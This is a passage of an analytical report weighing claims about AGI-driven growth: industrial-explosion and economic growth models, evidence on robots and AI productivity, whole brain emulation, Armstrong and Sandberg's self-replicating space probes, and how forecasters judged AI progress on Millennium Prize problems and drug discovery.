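Chips may be harder. According to the engineering company Exyte, a chip plant takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The most advanced plants also need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. One commenter on Binder's calculation thinks chips could be the main bottleneck, because even enormous spending may not speed up such a complicated industry. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build extra capacity to make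 up for the delays.

Binder's reply depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. His central estimate is that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, could replace about 130 people. This relies on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain took 100 times more computing than he assumes, the server would replace only one or two people, and chips would be one of the economy's largest expenses.

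Most factories take one to two years to build, but some projects have gone much faster. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, and xAI had its first 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis in 2024 after 122 days, partly because it moved into a disused factory. Builders must then fill a factory with machine tools, which cut and shape the parts of nearly every other machine, including other machine tools. Binder expects machine tools to be scarce at first.

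### What robots do now

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are fixed arms that repeat programmed movements, such as welding a car door. Companies installed 542,000 new ones that year, about as many as in each of the previous three years.

Robots that can move around and handle unfamiliar objects are much rarer. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, many of them for research and entertainment. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech said in early 2026 that its factory model was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

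One of the longest trials took place at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where robots from the company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and placed more than 90,000 parts. The forearm failed most often. Figure's target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly, but at 99%, a robot that handles 1,000 parts a day would still misplace ten. A factory without people would need other robots to correct those errors and replace broken forearms.

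Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced a person who cost $30 an hour. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla hopes eventually to make its full-sized one for $20,000. But Binder estimates that humanoids able to replace workers now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A $200,000 robot that worked 16 hours a day at 40% of human speed would take nearly three years to pay for itself, if it lasted that long.

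These figures don't refute Binder, who is describing what would happen once AI can do all human cognitive work. He thinks control is the missing part. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery, so machines can already do skilled work when something competent controls them. This is good evidence that machines can be dexterous enough, but weaker evidence that they can be durable enough, because these machines are expensive and people maintain them.

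### The simplest growth model

Economists can describe a self-expanding industry with one line:

g = sA − δ

Here g is the growth rate of capital (machines, buildings, robots and chips), s is the share of output that goes into building more capital, A is the output each unit of capital produces in a year, and δ (delta) is the fraction of capital that wears out in a year.

With A = 0.33, $3 of capital produces about $1 of output a year. If δ = 0.05 and the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, capital grows by 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. If it reinvests 80%, capital grows by about 21% a year and doubles in about three and a half years.

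Raising s, the share of output reinvested, to 80% would not sustain rapid growth in today's economy, because new machines need workers. In a standard model, doubling the capital without adding workers raises output by only about 23%, so A, the output per unit of capital, falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Growth at 80% reinvestment then drops to 11%, and two further doublings reduce it to 5% and then 1%. Growth stays at 21% only if A stays constant, which requires robots and AI to do the work that the new machines need. Nearly all of the argument for an industrial explosion follows from the assumption that they can.

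Doubling within a year requires a high A as well as a high s. Even at 80% reinvestment, A would have to be about 1.3, four times the value above. Binder's economy comes much closer to this because it concentrates on machinery, metals and factories, which produce far more per dollar of capital than houses do, and because its plants run much longer hours.

| How the economy operates | Plants at emergency wartime levels | Plants running every hour of the week |
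|---|---|---|
| Reinvests everything | Doubles in 1.2 years | Doubles in 9 months |
| Also leaves a substantial share for consumption | Doubles in 2.2 years | Doubles in 1.2 years |

These figures allow for construction delays and more expensive mining, but not for better technology, and they describe an economy that has already reorganized. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models the transition with an automated sector that starts from nothing, receives some of the ordinary economy's output each year and reinvests all its own. If Americans put $600 billion a year, about 2% of national output, into a sector that doubles every 1.2 years, it would take about six years to match the $34 trillion of capital that Binder counts in American industry and its infrastructure. Quadrupling the annual investment would shorten this to a little under four years.

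One reader asks who would buy so much, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Binder says that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which would take less than six years at 20 months each. Growth could continue after that if people found new things to want, or if governments and companies raced to outbuild each other, as Binder expects. Growth would then depend on politics as much as engineering. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) objects that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

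### What makes growth accelerate

With a constant A, an economy that doubles in one year takes another year to double again. Growth accelerates only if A rises, which can happen if better designs let each machine produce more or if machines become cheaper to make.

Davidson and Hadshar expect robot manufacturers to learn from experience, as makers of other products have. They estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with 38-fold if it doubled every year. The estimate is based on past industries, and learning could stop well before then if the designs reached physical limits.

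Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a more general condition for growth to accelerate. Doubling both capital and the resources put into research must more than double output. Using American data, they estimate that doubling research resources eventually raises productivity by only about 25%, because new ideas get harder to find. If twice the capital produces twice the output, the two effects together multiply output by 2.5, and growth accelerates. But if shortages of land or minerals mean that twice the capital produces only 1.5 times the output, the two effects together less than double output, and growth slows.

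Trammell and Korinek find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the increase but might not cause it alone.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI workers were cheap enough, output could grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, even without better technology. They estimate that the computing needed to replace one person would cost about $15,000. To reach that growth rate at that price, an economy would need to reinvest about 20% of its output, which many countries already do. At $150,000, it would need to reinvest all of its output. They also assume that computing alone can replace any worker, although replacing a bricklayer would also require a robot body.

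They examine nine objections, including regulation, a preference for human-made goods, and shortages of things that nobody can manufacture. They find that none rules out explosive growth, though regulation is among the more serious. They conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In Epoch AI's economic simulation *GATE* (2025), the speed of automation depends on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the available computing power. Some of that power trains better models, which can do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers", whose output pays for more chips. The simulated economy grows at 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year while automation spreads.

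In the default run of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), economic growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In a more cautious version, where investors are uncertain and workers can't change jobs, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. That is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century.

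The default run also predicts 23% world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the largest announced commitment. These figures may be so high partly because the model doesn't include robots. The *GATE* paper (2025) acknowledges that it treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so software that can lay a pipe differs from software that can write a contract only in how much computing it took to train. The model also leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, which biases its growth forecasts downward. GATE is useful for seeing which assumptions lead to fast growth, but its dates are unreliable.

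### The work that machines can't do

Many economists doubt that automation would lead to such growth while people still do some of the work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2019 paper that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. As machines make some things cheap, spending shifts to the rest, such as nursing and teaching. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, and it resembles Amdahl's law in computing. A similar effect can limit research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do extremely fast, though people still decide which matrix to invert.

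Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Suppose machines do some share of the economy's work in unlimited amounts and at no cost, while the output of all other work stays the same. Total output then rises to

(1 / (1 − share))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times its old level. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At zero, the scarcest task sets the limit, as four wheels and no engine make no car. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.6.

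| σ | Software (2% of output) | All cognitive work (a third) | 95% of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.6 | 1.03 times | 1.8 times | 89 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Free and unlimited software would therefore add very little by itself. The last column shows how much the result depends on a number that economists can estimate only from periods when machines did far less than 95% of the work.

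Binder answers that displaced workers would move to the tasks that still needed people. If that were one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects that somebody would have automated the last task by then. This is a strong reply to the table, which holds the remaining work fixed, although retraining accountants as electricians takes time. Binder adds that an industrial explosion doesn't depend on every kind of work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may do for decades, such as caring for a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten and rewiring an old building. Factories can multiply without the first two, but they do need electricians.

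The two sides also measure growth differently. Binder counts tonnes of steel and numbers of machines, while economists count the value of output at market prices. If steel becomes almost free, a hundredfold increase in steel may add little to the economists' total. Robot-built industry could therefore expand much faster than official growth figures would suggest.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. Both forecasts use ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks firms automated in each period. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and their main results weaken considerably if the true rate of automation was half as high.

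Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% in 2040, but expects at least 30% because it assumes that automation will come sooner. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Jones. These forecasts differ mainly on when machines will be able to do nearly everything. Even Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth if every task is eventually automated.

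### Low estimates and measured effects

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. That year he estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, and that automation would cut their costs by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method with different evidence on costs and tasks and got about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times as much.

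Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. The objection is fair if people use Acemoglu's estimate to argue against an industrial explosion. He was estimating the effects of tools that help with some existing tasks, so his figure provides little evidence about the effects of a system that could do all of them.

Studies of those tools have found mixed effects. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained the most. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR reported in February 2026 that some of the same programmers now seemed to be about 18% faster with newer tools. The margin of error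 was wide enough to include no speedup at all, but many programmers had left tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the true gain may have been larger.

Savings on single tasks may not improve a firm's finances. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records up to 2024. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

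The best evidence on manufacturing is older and comes from a study by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who used census data from 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of American manufacturing firms. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first. Productivity fell most at older firms, partly because they gave up management practices that had worked. Early adopters later grew faster than similar firms. New factories designed for robots from the start could avoid some of these losses, but their owners would first have to find out which designs work.

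## Brain emulation and space settlement

The most distant applications claimed for AGI are running human minds as software and settling other star systems and galaxies. The argument for both is mainly that physics allows them. Amodei expects emulation to take longer than his five-to-ten-year timeframe, while Hassabis has suggested that people could start settling the galaxy in 2030. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg co-wrote the most detailed studies of what each would involve, both from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

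### What counts as an emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to match the outward results, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

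If a model of a brain contains the right parts, and each part responds to its neighbours as the real one does, the whole model should behave like the brain. Emulation would therefore require an enormous amount of measurement, but nobody would need to solve the deep scientific problem of how the brain produces thought.

Brain emulation works only if there is some level of detail below which differences stop mattering. Programmers can ignore the individual electrons in a computer because its circuits treat any voltage within a certain range as a 1. In a turbulent fluid, however, small swirls change the large ones, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation may be infeasible if brains are similar in this respect. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop guessed that a model of neurons, synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and perhaps some of the chemistry inside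 cells would be enough.

### The six steps

1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals fix its structure in place after death. Laboratories do this routinely, but a whole human brain would have to survive with far less damage than they now tolerate.
2. Scan it. Machines cut the brain into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the roadmap asks for slices 50 nanometres thick and images that show details of 5 nanometres.
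3. Trace the wiring. Software lines up the images, follows each fibre from slice to slice and marks the synapses. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Infer how each cell and synapse behaves. The model needs to know which signals excite a neuron, how strongly, and how this changes with learning.
5. Simulate the brain, along with a body and surroundings for it to act in.
6. Validate the result against the original. One proposed test is to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers the training.

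Sandberg and Bostrom suggest emulating a worm first, then an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical activity within each cell is sufficient. The date depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. The paper estimated that a simpler model, which records only when each neuron fires, would need 10^18 calculations a second. A machine this fast would cost $1 million by 2019 on its optimistic trend or by 2042 on its cautious one. The first supercomputer to reach that speed started up in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the optimistic trend was badly wrong.

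Researchers have since run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons. These show that computers can handle that scale, but they don't copy any actual person's brain, because nobody has a wiring diagram of one. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the speed of communication between chips now limit such simulations more than processing power does.

### What laboratories have mapped

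| Sample | Neurons | Synapses | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | About 300 | About 5,000 | Complete, traced by hand from several animals |
| Fruit fly, whole brain (2024) | About 140,000 | More than 50 million | Complete, traced by AI and corrected by people |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) | About 120,000 | 523 million | Traced by AI; people have corrected a small fraction |
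| Human, a cubic millimetre of cortex (2024) | About 16,000 | About 150 million | Traced by AI; people have fully corrected 104 neurons |

Software outlined every neuron in the images of the fruit fly brain, but it sometimes split one neuron into several or merged two into one, so people had to correct it. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, fly laboratories first corrected the neurons that interested them, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest with help from volunteers. The finished diagram includes more than 50 million of the about 130 million synapses that software detected.

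AI has made tracing neurons much faster and cheaper. In 2018, people took an average of 11.2 hours to trace one fly neuron. Correcting an AI's tracing took them about 19 minutes per neuron, and the whole brain took 33 person-years. The total cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In 2025, another team released a wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with about 166,000 neurons.

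A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so mapping one would mean repeating the mouse project 1.4 million times. The microscopes took nearly six months to photograph the mouse sample. At that speed, one laboratory would need about 700,000 years to photograph a human brain, and finishing in ten years would take about 70,000 laboratories. The images would fill up to 2.8 billion terabytes before compression. At $100 a neuron, reconstructing all 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because human neurons are larger and more branched than those of a young fish.

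Scaling up from a mouse brain by volume gives a reasonable estimate of the work needed to scan a human brain, but a poor estimate of what the brain contains. It would imply about 170 billion neurons, twice the real number, because neurons are packed more densely in mouse brains than in human brains.

These are large but ordinary technical obstacles. Preserved tissue keeps for as long as imaging takes, and better AI could remove most of the human correction. Other methods may be cheaper, such as soaking the tissue in a gel that swells it until the synapses are visible under a light microscope.

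### Why the wiring does not determine the behaviour

Two circuits with identical wiring diagrams can behave very differently. If two neurons excite each other and each responds with 90% of the signal it receives, the signal shrinks to about 12% of its original strength after 20 passes between them, and the circuit goes quiet. If each responds with 110%, the signal grows almost sevenfold over the same 20 passes, and the circuit becomes more and more active.

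Biologists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, since 1986, but they have measured the electrical properties of only a few of its neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch, and the diagram doesn't show these signals.

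As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age. Either many of these connections hardly matter or something else compensates for the differences, and the wiring diagram can't show which.

Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have been building a digital worm since 2011. It can crawl, but as of 2025 it could not follow a scent or learn. BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024 with 136 neurons and a simulated body, zigzags towards a chemical as a real worm does. Its developers compared five types of neuron with direct electrical measurements, then had a program adjust the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings. The model may therefore reproduce the worm's movement through different mechanisms from the real worm's, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation.

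Another approach ignores the wiring and trains a neural network only on recordings of brain activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with data from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Their results suggest that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The best evidence that wiring can explain a lot comes from the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned its wiring diagram into a model of more than 127,000 neurons. They used earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and they adjusted only one number, which set the strength of all synapses together. The model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly about feeding and grooming. That is impressive for such a crude model, but these behaviors are fairly direct responses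 to a taste or a touch. The model's neurons also stay silent until stimulated and never learn. A model like this could not preserve an individual's memories.

Results from 2025 leave the same gap. Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues built a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, but it is controlled by an artificial network trained for the purpose rather than a copy of a fly's brain. Another team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva for two hours and plans to release the same fish's wiring diagram. Having both datasets for one animal is rare, and could show how much of a neuron's behaviour researchers can work out from its structure.

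Emulating a human brain would depend on inferring how neurons behave from a scan of preserved tissue. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of the brain, but in people they can record only tiny regions during medical treatment. They would therefore have to learn the rules relating structure to activity from small animals and apply them to human tissue. An AI system might discover rules that people have missed, but only if the scan contains the necessary information. If two synapses look the same under the microscope but behave differently in life, researchers would need a better scanning method.

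### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) address the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life has had plenty of time to spread through our galaxy, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. They argue that a civilisation much like ours could send self-copying probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. If so, aliens from millions of other galaxies could have reached us, which makes their absence even stranger. This argument depends little on whether the project takes fifty years or fifty thousand.

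The probes need a lot of energy, so the first stage is to surround the Sun with solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover a sphere the size of its orbit with iron half a millimetre thick. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The new collectors beam power to Mercury, so the mining speeds up.

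Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight as usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, one square kilometre of collectors would then lift about 33 kilograms a second. If half the material is usable, five years of lifting would supply about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Starting from one square kilometre, six rounds of 670-fold growth would produce more than enough collectors to surround the Sun. Allowing five years to turn rock into working collectors, they calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and that most of it would disappear in the last four.

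They say that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and the arithmetic supports this. If the collectors were only a tenth as productive, ten multiplications would be enough instead of six. But the loop has to include making every part. If the machines needed even one part from Earth, such as computer chips, they could multiply only as fast as Earth could send it. A self-expanding industry on Earth faces the same problem, but in space there are no suppliers nearby.

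### Launching the probes

The probes get their speed from a fixed launcher and carry rockets only for braking. The table shows how long the collectors would take to gather enough energy for each type.

| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light's | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to gather the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
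| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is an amount of energy expressed as time. Launching the fusion probes in six hours, with two for each galaxy, would mean sending about 70,000 a second. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated them at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 61 million kilometres long, slightly more than Mercury's average distance from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid a long barrel. The flights to the most distant galaxies would take billions of years.

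Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and builds more machines from what it finds there. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams but don't design it. They point out that bacteria copy themselves and that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The most detailed design they cite, by Robert Freitas in 1980, would weigh 500 tonnes and would take 500 years to copy itself.

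The difference is enormous because the probe needs fuel to brake, so each extra gram of replicator adds about 450 kilograms to the launch mass of a fusion probe. With Freitas's replicator, gathering the energy would take 11,400 years instead of six hours. That is still short compared with the age of the galaxy, so it barely weakens the argument about aliens, but it would invalidate a prediction about this century.

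The study also assumes an AI system small enough to fit in the replicator, automatic mines and factories on Mercury, and equipment that still works after billions of years in space. Its fusion rocket burns tritium, which would decay long before the probe arrived, so the probe would have to make a fresh supply or use another fuel. Its estimate of collisions with dust assumes that a probe can fold up until its front is one square centimetre. A 15-tonne probe with a front that small would be about 19 kilometres long even if it were as dense as iron.

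Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about dust and rocket efficiency. At 99% of the speed of light, about 31 probes must set out toward the most distant galaxy for one to arrive. The number grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They argue that most parts of the plan have alternatives, such as shields against dust or magnetic sails for braking. This is a fair answer for those parts, but every version of the plan needs a machine that can copy itself far from Earth.

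### From "possible" to "soon"

To get from physics to a prediction that AGI would soon achieve something, an advocate has to show four things:

1. Physical law allows the technology.
2. There is a series of achievable steps from existing technology to the new one.
3. AGI would find those steps quickly.
4. People or machines could carry them out quickly.

"Nothing forbids it" shows only that a technology is physically possible, which is the first of the four questions about feasibility. "Nature already does it" is stronger evidence because it shows that something similar works in practice, but nature rarely does exactly what advocates propose. Brains show that matter can think on about 20 watts, but no natural process reads the state of one brain and restarts it somewhere else. An acorn can grow into a tree that produces more acorns, but it needs soil, air and water, and the tree can't launch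 them into space.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task that can be done. From this they conclude that self-copying machines and AI are plausible "over the next few millennia". They warn that it is much harder to estimate whether, when and how anyone could build such machines than to show that physics allows them. Their study therefore does not support a date such as 2030. Even if a complete set of mining machines started work on Mercury that year, by their figures it would not finish until 2061.

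Anyone who argues that the technology will arrive soon must also assume that a shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding it back, and that the remaining steps that must be done one after another will take little time. Brain emulation offers some support for this. AI has already cut the human work of tracing a neuron from hours to minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, so a large number of capable AI researchers could make a big difference.

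Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, but it was not enough to emulate the worm because they lacked tools to control and record living neurons. They first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005. More intelligence might have produced those tools sooner, but it could not have replaced the measurements. But the measurements now look manageable. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed working out how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. With a few dozen microscopes, the experiments could take weeks once the methods worked. AGI might therefore produce a good worm emulation quickly, while human emulation would still need a much larger scanning industry and a reliable way to infer behaviour from dead tissue.

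The premise has less support for space settlement. Better designs would help, but somebody would still have to build the first self-sufficient factory, send it to Mercury and repair whatever failed there. Nobody has yet built such a factory, even on Earth.

Following the computer scientist Nick Szabo, Sandberg and Bostrom say that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its untested assumptions, along with experiments that would reduce the doubt about each. One such experiment for brain emulation is to train an animal, emulate its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers the training. A good first experiment for space settlement would be to build a factory on Earth that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials without human help.

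## How forecasters and critics have judged the projections

Listing a claim's untested assumptions shows how it could fail. Forecasters also estimate the probability that the claim will come true by a given date. People can later check who was right only if the forecast question specifies that date, a measurable event, and a rule for deciding whether the event has happened.

### From a promise to a question

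In Good Judgment Open's *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates will Insilico* (2025), the drug company Roche asked how many drugs found with Insilico Medicine's AI would have entered a phase 3 trial registered with the American regulator by that date. This is a good example of a checkable question, because anyone can count such trials without deciding whether the drugs are any good. The answer must have been zero, because Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, did not enter phase 3 until 7 July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

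Amodei's statement of August 2026 that it would be possible "to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years" gives a date but no measurable event and no rule for deciding whether it came true. "Most" could mean more than half of the thousands of named diseases, which are mostly rare, or the few that cause most deaths. "Cure" might include a pill that patients take for life. It is also unclear whether a cure would have to exist in a laboratory, win approval or reach patients. In 2036 Amodei and his critics could look at the same facts and both claim to have been right. The title of Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) is vaguer still, because it sets no date after which it would be false.

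Part of Amodei's claim could become this question:

> Will the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States be below 71 per 100,000 people in 2036, according to the final figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention?

The rate was about 142 in 2023 and has been falling by roughly 1.5% a year, which would bring it to about 117 in 2036, so a rate of 71 would require something new. The 95% fall that Amodei predicts would bring it to about 7. People who believe him should give the question a high probability, while those who expect ordinary progress should give it a very low one. The question covers only one disease in one country, so a fair test of his whole claim would need a dozen like it. It also doesn't test whether AI caused the fall.

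*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) shows how many details a claim can leave open. Its "AI Capability Conjecture" is that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research tasks in some fields of mathematics with some success. The weakest version is already true and the strongest would change the whole profession, so the conjecture can't be tested until each "some" is replaced with a number.

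Professionals get the wording wrong too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (LEAP) who answer monthly questions about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit. One early result looked like a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but 23% was the experts' estimate of the share of the panel that would later say "rapid" best described the state of AI. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

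### The Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, the typical expert on the panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially assisting in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later.

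The rules make it harder to judge whether the experts were far too cautious. The AI's help counts as substantial only if five specialists judge that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments), explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule let him put 2027 at almost zero (2%). He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

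The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as No, although machines have checked two proofs. Experts who answered 10% will score well even if they thought AI couldn't do the mathematics. The 2030 question is still open, and the Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't intend to hurry. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the path from the Riemann announcement to rigorous human understanding "undoubtedly" arduous. A question that depended on certification by the Lean and Mathlib communities would have closed within a day of the announcement.

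The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited Hassabis, who had suggested in January 2025 that DeepMind might solve one of the problems within about 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland says his forecast depended above all on how far to trust that statement. Hassabis was right about the problem and his timing was off by only a few months, but OpenAI solved it first.

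The case for the solution may also be stronger than it was in September. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no external force, which would remove the main objection to OpenAI's version. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

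Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part, has a more strictly worded question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 people. The Riemann proof would probably not count as independent work, because Alpöge guided it, and neither proof has yet been published in a peer-reviewed journal. On another Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), forecasters in late 2025 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem.

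Forecasters predicted too late a date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to thezvi, Metaculus users expected one in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and around 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Many users rarely update their answers, so the site's figure lagged behind what people believed, but hardly anyone expected 2026. Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, did somewhat better. In February, traders in a very small market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave a 20% chance to a proof by people and AI together and a 75% chance to no proof.

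AI researchers were already cautious in 2023, when the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them about dozens of tasks. One task was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. As a group, they thought it would take well over a decade for AI to have an even chance of doing this.

### Sales of AI-discovered drugs

LEAP participants also forecast what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. The typical expert predicted 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, superforecasters predicted 45% and members of the public 15%.

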